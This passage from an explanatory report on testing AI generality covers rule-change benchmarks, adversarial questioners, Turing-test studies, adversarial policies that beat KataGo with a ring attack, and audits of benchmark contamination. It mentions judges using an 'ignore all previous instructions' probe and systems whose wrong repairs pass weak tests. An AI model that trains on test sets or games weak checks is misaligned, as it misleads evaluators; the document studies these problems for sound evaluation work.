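Samothrakis and colleagues propose changing the rules in the middle of a game without warning. They borrow the term *Knightian uncertainty* from economics, where it means uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. A dice player knows the odds, and someone new to a board game can learn its rules by playing, but in a game of Knightian uncertainty the player doesn't know which games are possible.

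In a game with changing rules, the transition function (the rule that decides what follows each action), the rewards, and the sets of actions and observations can all change abruptly at any point. Partway through a game of chess, the rook might begin to move like a bishop. A program that has learnt to value rooks for their long straight moves would then misjudge nearly every position. In a more extreme example, a backgammon player suddenly has to play draughts with the remaining pieces, without having seen draughts before.

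The suggested benchmark has two levels. A system first learns ordinary chess and then faces near variants, such as chess with a random starting position or unusual pieces. After training on those, it faces distant games such as poker and backgammon. It receives perhaps 5 to 10 demonstrations of each new game but no model of it, so it can't search ahead. The other examples go from Texas Hold'em to other kinds of poker and then to chess or Go, and from *Super Mario Bros* to fan-made levels and then to *Pac-Man*.

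This benchmark is easier than the definition suggests. The games change between training and testing rather than during play, and the demonstrations show that something has changed. The proposed games are also famous, so a language model will have read about all of them. To test the definition itself, someone would have to invent changes, keep them secret and introduce them partway through a game. If developers learn that a test often changes how a piece moves, they can train a system on thousands of such changes, and handling a rook that moves in a new way becomes another trained skill.

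An unannounced change also has to leave evidence that a competent player could notice. If the rook's new move can be discovered only by trying it, a good player may never try it, and loses nothing by not knowing about it. A fairer test would let the opponent make a rook move that used to be illegal, or have the program explicitly reject one that used to be legal. The tester can then count how many turns the player takes to respond.

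### Failing to notice, understand or adapt

A low score under new rules may have several causes, and the tester needs a separate check for each. The first check is to run the same system on the familiar version. If it also does badly there, the new rules probably aren't the cause. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* found that weaker models fell short even at ordinary tic-tac-toe, and that the strongest ones failed early in Connect Four.

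The system also has to perceive the change. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested how well models that can read images count the pieces in altered chess starting positions. Three models that reason before answering, including OpenAI's o3, got more than 26 per cent right, while two models that don't reason first got less than 10 per cent. On counting tasks with game boards, o3 averaged about 2 per cent. A tester who had shown such a model a picture of a new game might have blamed its bad moves on rigid thinking when it couldn't see the board properly. These models are old, but that mistake is still easy to make.

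To check whether a system understands a new rule, the tester can ask a question that requires the rule but no strategy. *Reasoning or Reciting?* swapped the bishops and knights in chess, then asked which squares the bishops should start on. A wrong answer means that the model hasn't understood the instruction. A right answer followed by ordinary chess moves points to a failure to adapt. When a rule changes during play, the tester can run one version with a warning and one without. A system that succeeds only when warned has trouble noticing the change, while one that fails both versions may have trouble understanding or adapting to it.

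A system may fail because of how the rules are worded. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes controls for this in a set of 474 games. Some versions retell the same rules as a story about a subject such as health care or law, some add irrelevant sentences, and some begin with the complete record of a different game. If a system fails only when given the other game's record first, it may be confusing the two sets of rules.

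A system that has noticed and understood a rule may still fail to plan with it. In one of Li and colleagues' games, the player assigns guests to rooms in a haunted inn, subject to hidden taboos. Opus 5 stated the relevant taboos correctly but gave each guest the first room that worked, which left no safe room for a later guest. In the next round, it saved the flexible rooms for later. A tester who recorded only the lost round would have missed both the lack of foresight that caused the loss and the recovery.

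Finally, the tester has to know whether people can cope with the change. One of Armstrong's readers imagined taking a mute person off the street and requiring them to download voice software, talk to the judge and avoid arousing suspicion. Most people would probably fail, so a machine's failure would be very weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence. Suppose 80 per cent of people and 95 per cent of narrow systems fail after a change, and generally competent systems fail as often as people. If the tester starts with a probability of 0.1 that a system is generally competent, a failure lowers that probability only to 0.086. If 5 per cent of people failed instead, a failure would lower it to 0.006.

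Another reader suggested judging the pattern of failures across many tasks. A machine that says it has no ear for music is like many people, but one that also can't paint, make a video or do anything else on a long list looks less human. Someone objected that he himself had no talent for music, video, painting or poetry. The list therefore has to mix different kinds of ability, so that a person who fails one task will probably manage some of the others.

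## Letting an opponent choose the questions

A tester with a large pool of questions can draw some at random or let someone who wants the system to fail pick them. Random questions give a fair estimate of how often the system fails, but they find rare failures slowly. If developers have prepared the system for most of the pool, those rare failures are the best evidence of how narrow it is.

### What a hostile questioner adds

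Suppose a narrow system correctly answers the 98 per cent of the pool that its developers prepared it for and fails the other 2 per cent. Its chance of answering n random questions without a failure is 0.98<sup>n</sup>, which is 0.67 for 20 questions and 0.13 for 100. The tester would need 149 random questions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the system failed only one question in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 random questions for the same chance, while an opponent who could find a question the system fails would need to ask only that one.

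Few opponents can immediately find a question the system answers badly, but most can do better than choosing questions at random. They can guess what the developers overlooked and follow a shaky answer with harder questions on the same subject.

| Chance that each question hits a weakness | Survives 5 questions | Survives 20 | Survives 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (random choice) | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
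| 5% | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |

A pass is stronger evidence of generality when an opponent chooses the questions. A general system that fails only 0.1 per cent of the pool passes 20 random questions with probability 0.98, compared with 0.67 for the narrow system, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.5. If an opponent is ten times as likely as chance to hit a weakness in either system, the ratio is about 71. A tester who started with a probability of 0.1 that the system was general would raise it to 0.14 after the system passed the random questions, or to 0.89 after it passed the opponent's.

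The opponent's questions cannot be used to estimate how often a system fails, though. A failure that took a week to find might affect one user in ten or one in a million. A tester who needs that number must draw many questions at random, since 20 correct answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14 per cent.

### Average, worst case and regret

An opponent who can design whole environments, and not just pick questions, needs some limits. Let V(e) be the system's score in environment e, and V*(e) the best score that any player could get there. A tester might care about:

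- the average score, Σ p(e)V(e), where p(e) is the probability of drawing e;
- the worst case, which is the lowest V(e);
- the *regret*, V*(e) − V(e), which is how far the system falls short of the best achievable score.

Here are some invented scores for a system that has to find its way to a goal:

| Environment | System's score | Best achievable | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 95 | 100 | 5 |
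| Small maze | 70 | 90 | 20 |
| Maze with a long detour | 20 | 85 | 65 |
| Maze with the goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all four are equally likely, the average is about 46, which hides the trouble with detours. An opponent who only wants a low score will wall in the goal. As with an environment built to defeat one particular predictor, we learn nothing from a failure in that maze, because nobody could have reached the goal. An opponent looking for the highest regret will choose the detour instead.

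Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, turned this into a method called PAIRED. They wanted better training environments, but the same reasoning works for tests. PAIRED uses three programs. One designs mazes by placing the start, the goal and the obstacles. The second, the *protagonist*, is the system in training. The third, the *antagonist*, tries the same mazes. The designer and the antagonist both receive the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's as their reward, and the protagonist gets a higher reward for narrowing that gap.

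If the designer walls in the goal, both players score zero, and so does the designer. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) states that unsolvable levels have a maximum regret of 0. The designer doesn't gain by making mazes needlessly hard, either. Quick solutions score more, so the gap between the players is biggest on the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the designer has to find a harder one.

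Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with placing obstacles at random and with worst-case training, in which the designer minimised the protagonist's score. They then tested the trained systems on mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, systems trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials, against 10 per cent after worst-case training and none after random training. In a harder maze, the figures were 18 per cent, zero and zero. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, but worst-case training also failed in a different setting. When there was no limit on how hard the opponent could push a simulated hopping robot, it drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there.

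The best achievable score, V*(e), is usually unknown. PAIRED uses the antagonist's score instead, so a maze that the antagonist can't solve counts as zero regret even if a solution exists. A test designer could use people as the antagonist. The opponent would then get credit for a task only if people did much better at it than the system, which rules out impossible tasks but also misses any weakness the system shares with people.

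### The judges in Turing tests

Turing's game includes a hostile questioner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a machine has to withstand questions, over many trials, from someone who knows that one of the two players is a machine. Several much-publicised passes fell far short of this standard. Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of judges in 2014 and PC Therapist fooled 50 per cent in 1991, but the trials were too small to show how either program would do against an average interrogator.

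Much stricter terms appear in a bet between the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, set stakes of $20,000 on Kapor's prediction that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published the rules:

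- Three judges each interview four candidates by text message. One candidate is the computer and the other three are people, whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation.
- Each interview lasts two hours, which makes 24 hours of questioning in all. Candidates may invent their life stories.
- At least two of the three judges must decide that the computer is human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

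The computer has to meet both conditions by the end of 2029. A committee of three picks the judges. Kapor and Kurzweil each sit on it or name someone who does, and those two members choose the third. Kapor's side therefore has a say in how tough the judges are, although the rules don't require the judges to be experts.

Even a person could fail the ranking condition. If a fourth person took the computer's place and nobody could tell the candidates apart, that person would finish in the top half only half the time, ignoring ties. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. On ranking alone, and again ignoring ties, a perfect imitator would have a probability of 0.875 of passing at least one of three independent trials and 0.125 of passing all three. The committee should decide how many passes are required before the final session.

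The bet was still open in October 2025. Barnett (2020) had posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus. By then 525 people had made forecasts, which together gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. Metaculus also had a separate question on when an AI would first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test. The central forecast was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

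The pass that Jones and Bergen reported in 2025 came from much shorter games. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, they recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that supplies paid participants for research. Each played eight rounds, as either a judge or a human witness. Judges chatted with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Judges picking at random would give the program a win rate of 50 per cent.

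| Program | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without one | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, writes in slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and the two main models after trying five sets of instructions and seven models in earlier games. Because the judges were new, the result is unlikely to have been luck, but the researchers had still selected for success in this particular game.

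ELIZA was there to check that the judges were paying attention. They usually spotted it, so they weren't simply guessing. Some judges it fooled thought an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic.

The judges were not very hostile. The median game had eight messages. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50 per cent. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the sort Turing had in mind. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either. The results show that GPT-4.5 could pass for human in casual conversation, but not how it would have done against a judge who spent two hours deliberately trying to expose it.

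The judges were not experts either. Those who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at identifying them. This is some evidence that not every specialist would have recognized GPT-4.5 as a machine, but knowing about chatbots or using them often isn't the same as practice at telling them from people. Jones and Bergen left it to future work to recruit experts, lengthen the conversations and reward judges for correct answers.

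### Questions written to fool a model

Researchers have also used hostile questioners to build data sets. In natural language inference, a program reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage makes the statement true, makes it false or leaves it open. By 2019, the best programs were scoring close to human level on the usual test sets. Yixin Nie and colleagues responded with Adversarial NLI (2020), for which paid writers tried to fool a specific model. A writer received a passage and a target answer, such as "false", wrote a statement to fit, and immediately saw how the model classified it. If the model gave a different answer, other people checked that the statement fit the target.

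After the first round, the researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the new questions, and had the writers try to fool it. They ran three rounds in all. A later model trained on questions from all three got 73.8 per cent of the first round's test questions right, 48.9 per cent of the second's and 44.4 per cent of the third's, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing.

Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench in 2020 to make this kind of testing permanent. Its website let people try to fool current models at four tasks, including question answering and spotting hate speech. Whenever models caught up, a new round would begin against better ones. MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, later took over the site, but fixed benchmarks remained the usual way to compare models. The approach survives in red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a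 model before a company releases it, and in filtering questions for benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of expert questions, tried each submission on leading models and kept those the models failed.

More recent work has used a program as the opponent. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, attacked the scoring of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified without changing its questions. Systems taking this benchmark try to repair 500 faults in real software, and a repair counts as correct if it passes tests written for the original fix. Yu and colleagues generated wrong repairs that looked plausible and passed these tests, then generated new tests to catch them.

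Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 faults. The old tests had accepted 11,041 repairs by the 30 top-ranked systems. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these, or nearly 20 per cent. The leading system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which put it fifth, and all 30 systems changed rank. For one fault, the correct repair had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The old tests only used passwords that were already text, so 25 repairs that skipped the conversion passed. An added test can also be too strict if it requires some detail of the official repair that other correct repairs don't need, and they included a step to prevent this.

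### A poor Go player that beats the best programs

Go is a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any person. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could get the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but had no access to the network's internal settings. It learnt to beat KataGo without learning to play well in general.

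Training the first adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 per cent even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

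Amateurs easily beat both adversaries, even though the adversaries beat KataGo and KataGo beats the best professionals. Even many ordinary games between KataGo and strong players would probably not have revealed this weakness, because strong players don't play like the adversaries. Human experts have since learnt to copy the ring attack without a computer's help. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, it also works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

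Repairing the weakness has proved very difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training games. The improved KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But a newly trained one won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games with a different trick, which got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. In those games KataGo examined 512 positions per move, still well above the superhuman level of about 64.
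- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of training against ever newer adversaries. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing, then won 81 per cent of games against the result at 512 positions per move.
- They built a Go program around a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind was to blame. Ring attacks beat that too. They now suspect the practice of training a program by having it play itself.

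A tester who only reran the original attack on the improved KataGo would have concluded that its developer had solved the problem. Each test therefore needs a new opponent, not just the last opponent's questions.

If Ke Jie is right, people are still finding ways to exploit Go programs. Ke, a former world number one, lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news story from August, reports his claim in a livestream that people can now beat the top programs by playing like an idiot. He said that the program follows the player's chaotic moves and its position slowly collapses, even if it starts with a nine-stone advantage. He also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the method. His remarks are weaker evidence than a match record, but they fit the earlier experiments.

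A match a month earlier shows how different ordinary play is. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, winning the deciding game with steady, cautious play. But he started with two extra stones and had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Even with these advantages, most people in the Go world had expected him to lose.

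### The "Turing Test of the gaps"

Given enough time, an opponent can find a weakness in any system. One of Armstrong's commenters worried that this would produce a "Turing Test of the gaps". Once machines could chat, sceptics would ask them to compose music, and once they could do that, to do calculus. He saw no reason to hold computers to a higher standard than people.

He was right about a search without limits. If the opponent always finds a failure, general and narrow systems both fail, so failing doesn't show which kind a system is. People would fail too, since everyone is susceptible to optical illusions and trick questions.

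Another commenter's answer is to judge the pattern of failures rather than any single failure. This works only if the tester knows what patterns people show, which the tester can learn by giving the same tasks to a human control group.

A machine can get the same score as a person even though its failures are very unlike a person's. Suppose each fails three tasks out of ten. Of the control group, 60 per cent failed each of the person's three tasks, but only 5 per cent failed each of the machine's. If failures on different tasks are independent, the chance that a random member of the group fails all three is 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or 0.216, for the person's tasks and 0.05<sup>3</sup>, or one in 8,000, for the machine's. Real failures are not independent, because someone who can't read music will fail every task that requires it, so it is better to count how many members of the control group failed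 all three than to multiply.

Tseng and colleagues use a similar idea in one of their standards for Go programs. A program is "human robust" if no opponent can lead it into a game-losing blunder that a person wouldn't make. KataGo fails this standard because it can lose to the ring attack, which novices can learn to defend against in a short lesson.

The opponent should have the same opportunities against a machine as against a person. The Go adversaries practised on a fixed copy of KataGo that never learnt from its defeats, whereas a person would start watching for rings of stones after losing to one. A tester could instead give the opponent two hours with each candidate, machine or human, and let all of them remember what happened. The tester could also explain the trick to the machine and see whether it can then avoid it, as a person could.

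A test of general competence should count only a machine's failures at tasks that most of the control group can do, and ignore any task where it does better than people. Requiring the machine to match the human pattern exactly would penalize it for differences that aren't signs of incompetence. Jones and Bergen found that judges were especially accurate when they took a witness's ignorance as a sign of humanity, so a machine could fail by knowing too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a machine that refused to lie would fail as soon as someone asked whether it was a machine.

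This also answers much of the commenter's objection. A sceptic can keep moving to new tasks, but only to ones that most people can manage. If the machine keeps failing those, the gaps are real. If each new failure takes the opponent longer to find, the sceptic's case is getting weaker. A tester should therefore report how many questions the opponent asked before finding a failure, both in the machine and in the human controls. The tester should also fix the opponent's time limit and the standard for a pass before anyone sees the results.

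### Ranking systems on hostile questions

Questions chosen to defeat one system are unfair for comparing it with others. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 50 that both miss. If a tester keeps only the 100 questions that A got wrong, A scores zero and B scores 50 per cent. Keeping only the questions that B got wrong would reverse the scores. Other models built from A would probably also do badly on A's set, since they are likely to share many of its weaknesses.

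Phang and colleagues studied this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), choosing questions against each of 18 models. Questions chosen against stronger models were harder, but the ranking of the models was unstable and depended heavily on which model the questions had been chosen against.

An opponent who looks for questions a model gets wrong will also collect questions where the answer key is wrong. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of the 1,000 questions, and a strong model truly fails 2 per cent of the others, or about 20 more. If the model answers the 20 miskeyed questions correctly, it appears to fail about 40, and half of those failures are the tester's errors. That share grows as the model improves. This is why Nie and colleagues had other people check every question that fooled their model. A tester who skips this check may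 reward systems for agreeing with a faulty key.

The simplest remedy is to leave the target model, and any close relatives, out of the ranking. If the tester needs to rank them too, they can give each system its own opponent, with the same skill, access and time, and compare how long each system lasts. The opponents will ask different questions, so luck plays a larger part and the tester needs several opponents per system. Yu and colleagues could run the same new tests on every competitor because they aimed them at generated wrong repairs, not at any one competitor's work.

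## Checking whether a system was trained on the test

Testers can't always keep a test secret, and people who judge a reported pass usually had no say in how the testers protected the test. They have to work out afterwards whether the system had seen it. In the earlier example, a 20 per cent chance that developers had optimised a narrow system for the test cut the probability of general competence after a pass from 0.91 to 0.37. An audit can replace the 20 per cent guess with an estimate based on evidence.

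### Deciding what to look for

A check that catches one kind of exposure to a test can miss another completely, so the auditor should begin by listing the ways the system could have been exposed. Suppose a test includes the question, "A train leaves at 9.40 and takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive?"

| Kind of exposure | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The training data contain the question and its answer, 11.05. |
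| Paraphrase | The training data ask when an 85-minute film will end if it starts at 9.40. |
| Look-alike training | The system practised on thousands of other questions about times and durations. |
| Leaked grading rule | The system has learnt that the marking program accepts only "11:05", with a colon, although the question doesn't mention this. |

A system may also look up answers during the test, which an auditor can find out only from the logs of what it did.

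Exact copies and paraphrases of test items are both contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This definition blurs the line between a paraphrase and a look-alike, and it means that a more general problem solved by the same method can be a duplicate too.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items, usually by looking for long stretches of identical text. The GPT-3 filter matched runs of 13 words, and the GPT-4 filter matched runs of 50 characters. Only someone who has the training data can run this check, which normally means the developer. Olmo 3 is an exception because its developers published its training data.

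Matching text doesn't always mean that a test question leaked. A reading question that quotes a famous speech will match every web page that quotes the same passage, even if none of them includes the question. Missing reworded items is a more serious error. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and from MBPP, the set of short programming tasks. All their filters together removed only 10.87 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57 per cent of the MBPP duplicates.

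They had found these duplicates by searching for texts with similar meanings. A program turned each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts on similar subjects, and a language model then judged whether the closest pairs were duplicates. Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate in Olmo 3's training data, as did about three quarters of the CodeForces problems. The model wrongly flagged at most 5.5 per cent of the pairs that people had labelled as different, but real duplicates are rare. If only one pair in 100 were a duplicate, that error rate would produce about five false matches for every real one. The researchers therefore had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs.

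Even exact copies of test questions can get past a developer's filters. At least 49.5 per cent of the ZebraLogic test set was in the data for one of Olmo 3's later training stages. The Olmo team has since fixed the error, which outsiders could find only because the team had published the data.

### Unusually low loss

Most auditors have only the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of one. Its *loss* on a text of n tokens measures how badly it predicted them:

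loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the correct i-th token. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.97, the loss is 0.03, and the model may well have memorized the text.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how sensitive this check is. They trained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. For each number of copies, they estimated the lowest loss on the test that models could reach with unlimited computing. This floor fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 3 per cent and 97 per cent for each correct token. Nearly all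 the contaminated models, including those trained on one copy, had a loss below the floor for no copies.

The models' test scores were a much weaker sign of contamination. Models trained on up to about 10 copies of the test solved hardly more problems than uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies the scores rose sharply. A model can therefore have seen a test several times, and have a loss that reveals this, without scoring noticeably higher.

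A model can also have low loss on a test it wasn't trained on, because some questions are so formulaic that any good model will predict them well, and others quote well-known texts. The auditor can allow for this by comparing the result with the same model's loss on newly written questions of the same type, or with other models' loss on the test. The check is of little use if the model was trained on reworded versions of the questions, and outsiders can't run it unless the developer reveals the model's probabilities.

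A related check is to give the model the first half of a test question and see whether it produces the rest word for word. This works on models that output only text, but the first half may make the second easy to guess, as when a model could continue "Roses are red" without having seen the test.

### New questions and altered ones

An auditor can also write new questions in the style of the old ones and compare a system's scores on the two sets. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points for some models on the new set, GSM1k, but hardly fell for the strongest models.

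The new questions may be harder than the old ones, so the auditor should compare their difficulty by giving both sets to people, or to models that finished training before the old set came out. There must also be enough new questions. If a model gets 85 per cent of 1,000 old questions right and 80 per cent of 200 new ones, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a gap of 5 could easily be due to chance.

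This comparison can miss a large effect even with plenty of questions. In Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment, training on exact copies of half the questions raised Olmo 3's accuracy from 66.0 per cent to 87.9 per cent on that half and to 87.3 per cent on the other half. An auditor who used the other half as the new questions would have seen a gap of 0.6 points and cleared a model that had gained more than 20. The researchers recommend also testing the model on a different benchmark from the same field, one on which it scores well above chance. If training has raised the score on only one of the benchmarks, the improvement is probably narrow.

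Changing the old questions slightly is another way to catch a system that has learnt particular tasks. Gavin and Justin Lo did this in October 2026 with MaxxBench, which is based on DeepSWE, a test of AI programming agents. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's developers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of them, for instance by requiring lower-case filenames, and updates the reference solutions and marking to match.

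Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, repeated the comparison with two recent Chinese models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8 per cent on the original tasks and 68.0 per cent on the altered ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had become too closely fitted to familiar tasks. They may be right, but the altered tasks may simply be harder, which would also fit the similar size of the two drops, 15.8 and 13.3 points. Testing a model that finished training before DeepSWE came out would help separate the two explanations. If its score also fell by 14 points, the alterations themselves would explain nearly all of the drop in the other two models.

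### Letting a model write past its answer

The main part of the Benchleaking study provides much stronger evidence. It tested four *base models*, language models that have completed pre-training, the long first stage of learning from text, but not the later training that turns them into assistants. Testers usually show a base model a few solved examples and a new question, then stop it once it has answered. Qin and colleagues let the models keep writing and compared whatever came after the answer with the rest of the test, leaving out the question they had asked and the examples they had shown.

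They ran this on 20 benchmarks and counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, all the answer options or any accompanying passage, and the correct answer together. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. For a programming task, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not just write a program that worked.

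The table shows the percentage of items each model reproduced from some of the benchmarks. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming tasks, and HumanEval+ has the same tasks with stricter marking. OpenBookQA contains school-level science questions, and GPQA contains graduate-level ones. The task in WinoGrande is to work out whom or what an ambiguous sentence refers to.

| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base |
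|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 73.8 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | 34.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WinoGrande | 14.4 | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| HumanEval+ | 6.1 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". After one OpenBookQA question, it produced 15 more, of which 14 matched the test completely. It is very hard to see how a model could do this without having trained on the test. According to Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), the company released the model as it was at the end of pre-training, so the test questions must have been in the pre-training data.

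The matches don't show how the copies got in, or whether anyone at Baidu knew. All these benchmarks are public, and a web crawler that downloads a whole file will keep the questions in order.

WinoGrande is the one clear false alarm. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by a single word, such as a surgeon who "always got the easier cases" in one sentence and the "harder" cases in the other. A model given one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. All four models reproduced 13 or 14 per cent of the test, including the two with few matches elsewhere, and Qin and colleagues say that these matches aren't evidence of leakage.

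HumanEval+ shows how much the strict rule can miss. ERNIE reproduced 98.8 per cent of the test's questions, but it reproduced both the question and the official solution in only 6.1 per cent of cases. The official solutions in HumanEval+ can differ from those in HumanEval, so a model that recites a HumanEval solution may not match.

Finding no matches is therefore only weak evidence that a model was not trained on the test, as the researchers point out. The model may have learnt paraphrases, seen too few copies of the test to recite it, or be able to recite it only in response to a different prompt. In the MMLU runs, the output limit was 256 tokens, which leaves room for only a few questions after each answer.

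Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a system trained on the test, and uses a check that catches 60 per cent of systems that did and never flags one that didn't. If the check finds nothing, that chance falls to about 9 per cent. Assuming that general systems are as likely as narrow ones to have trained on the test, the probability that a system that passes is generally competent rises from 0.37 to about 0.55. The audit was worth doing, but that probability is still below the 0.91 that a secret test could have given.

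### Correcting a contaminated score

Qin and colleagues then calculated an "Anti-Hack score" for each model by marking every leaked item wrong while still counting it in the total number of items. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell only from 77.95 to 76.48.

Marking leaked items wrong overcorrects for leakage, because a model that has seen a question might have been able to answer it anyway. Under this rule, ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.66. It had reproduced all but six of the 164 problems, so 3.66 was the highest score it could get, regardless of its programming ability. The rule also marks WinoGrande items wrong when they are mistakenly flagged as leaked, which accounts for about a third of the small loss in DeepSeek's average.

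Another way to correct the score is to leave the leaked items out altogether. The published figures make it possible to work out how ERNIE did on the items it had not reproduced:

| Benchmark | Original score | Leaked items marked wrong | Leaked items left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86 |
| GPQA | 59.2 | 32.8 | about 50 |

On GPQA, ERNIE got about 76 per cent of the leaked questions right and 50 per cent of the rest. The other three models scored between 47.5 and 50.9 per cent on the whole test, so ERNIE's lead disappears on the questions it had not reproduced. On OpenBookQA, leakage made almost no difference because ERNIE answered nearly every question correctly, leaked or not.

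The choice of correction decides the ranking:

| Average over 20 benchmarks | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |
| Marked wrong if the question alone matched | 74.45 | 76.41 | 71.06 | 60.93 |
| Leaked items left out (approximate) | 78 | 80 | 80 | 84 |

ERNIE still ranks first if the leaked items are left out. Its score on the remaining items probably overstates its ability, because a model that can reproduce 80 per cent of a test has very likely been trained on the other 20 per cent too. Its HumanEval result would also depend on only six problems. ERNIE's true average is probably between 68.55 and 84, which is too wide a range to tell whether it is better or worse than the others. Qin and colleagues have shown that ERNIE's published lead can't be trusted, but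 not that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

An auditor could narrow the range by giving the leaked and unleaked GPQA questions to a model that had reproduced neither set. If that model also did much better on the leaked questions, it would show that those questions are easier.

### Rules that nobody told the system

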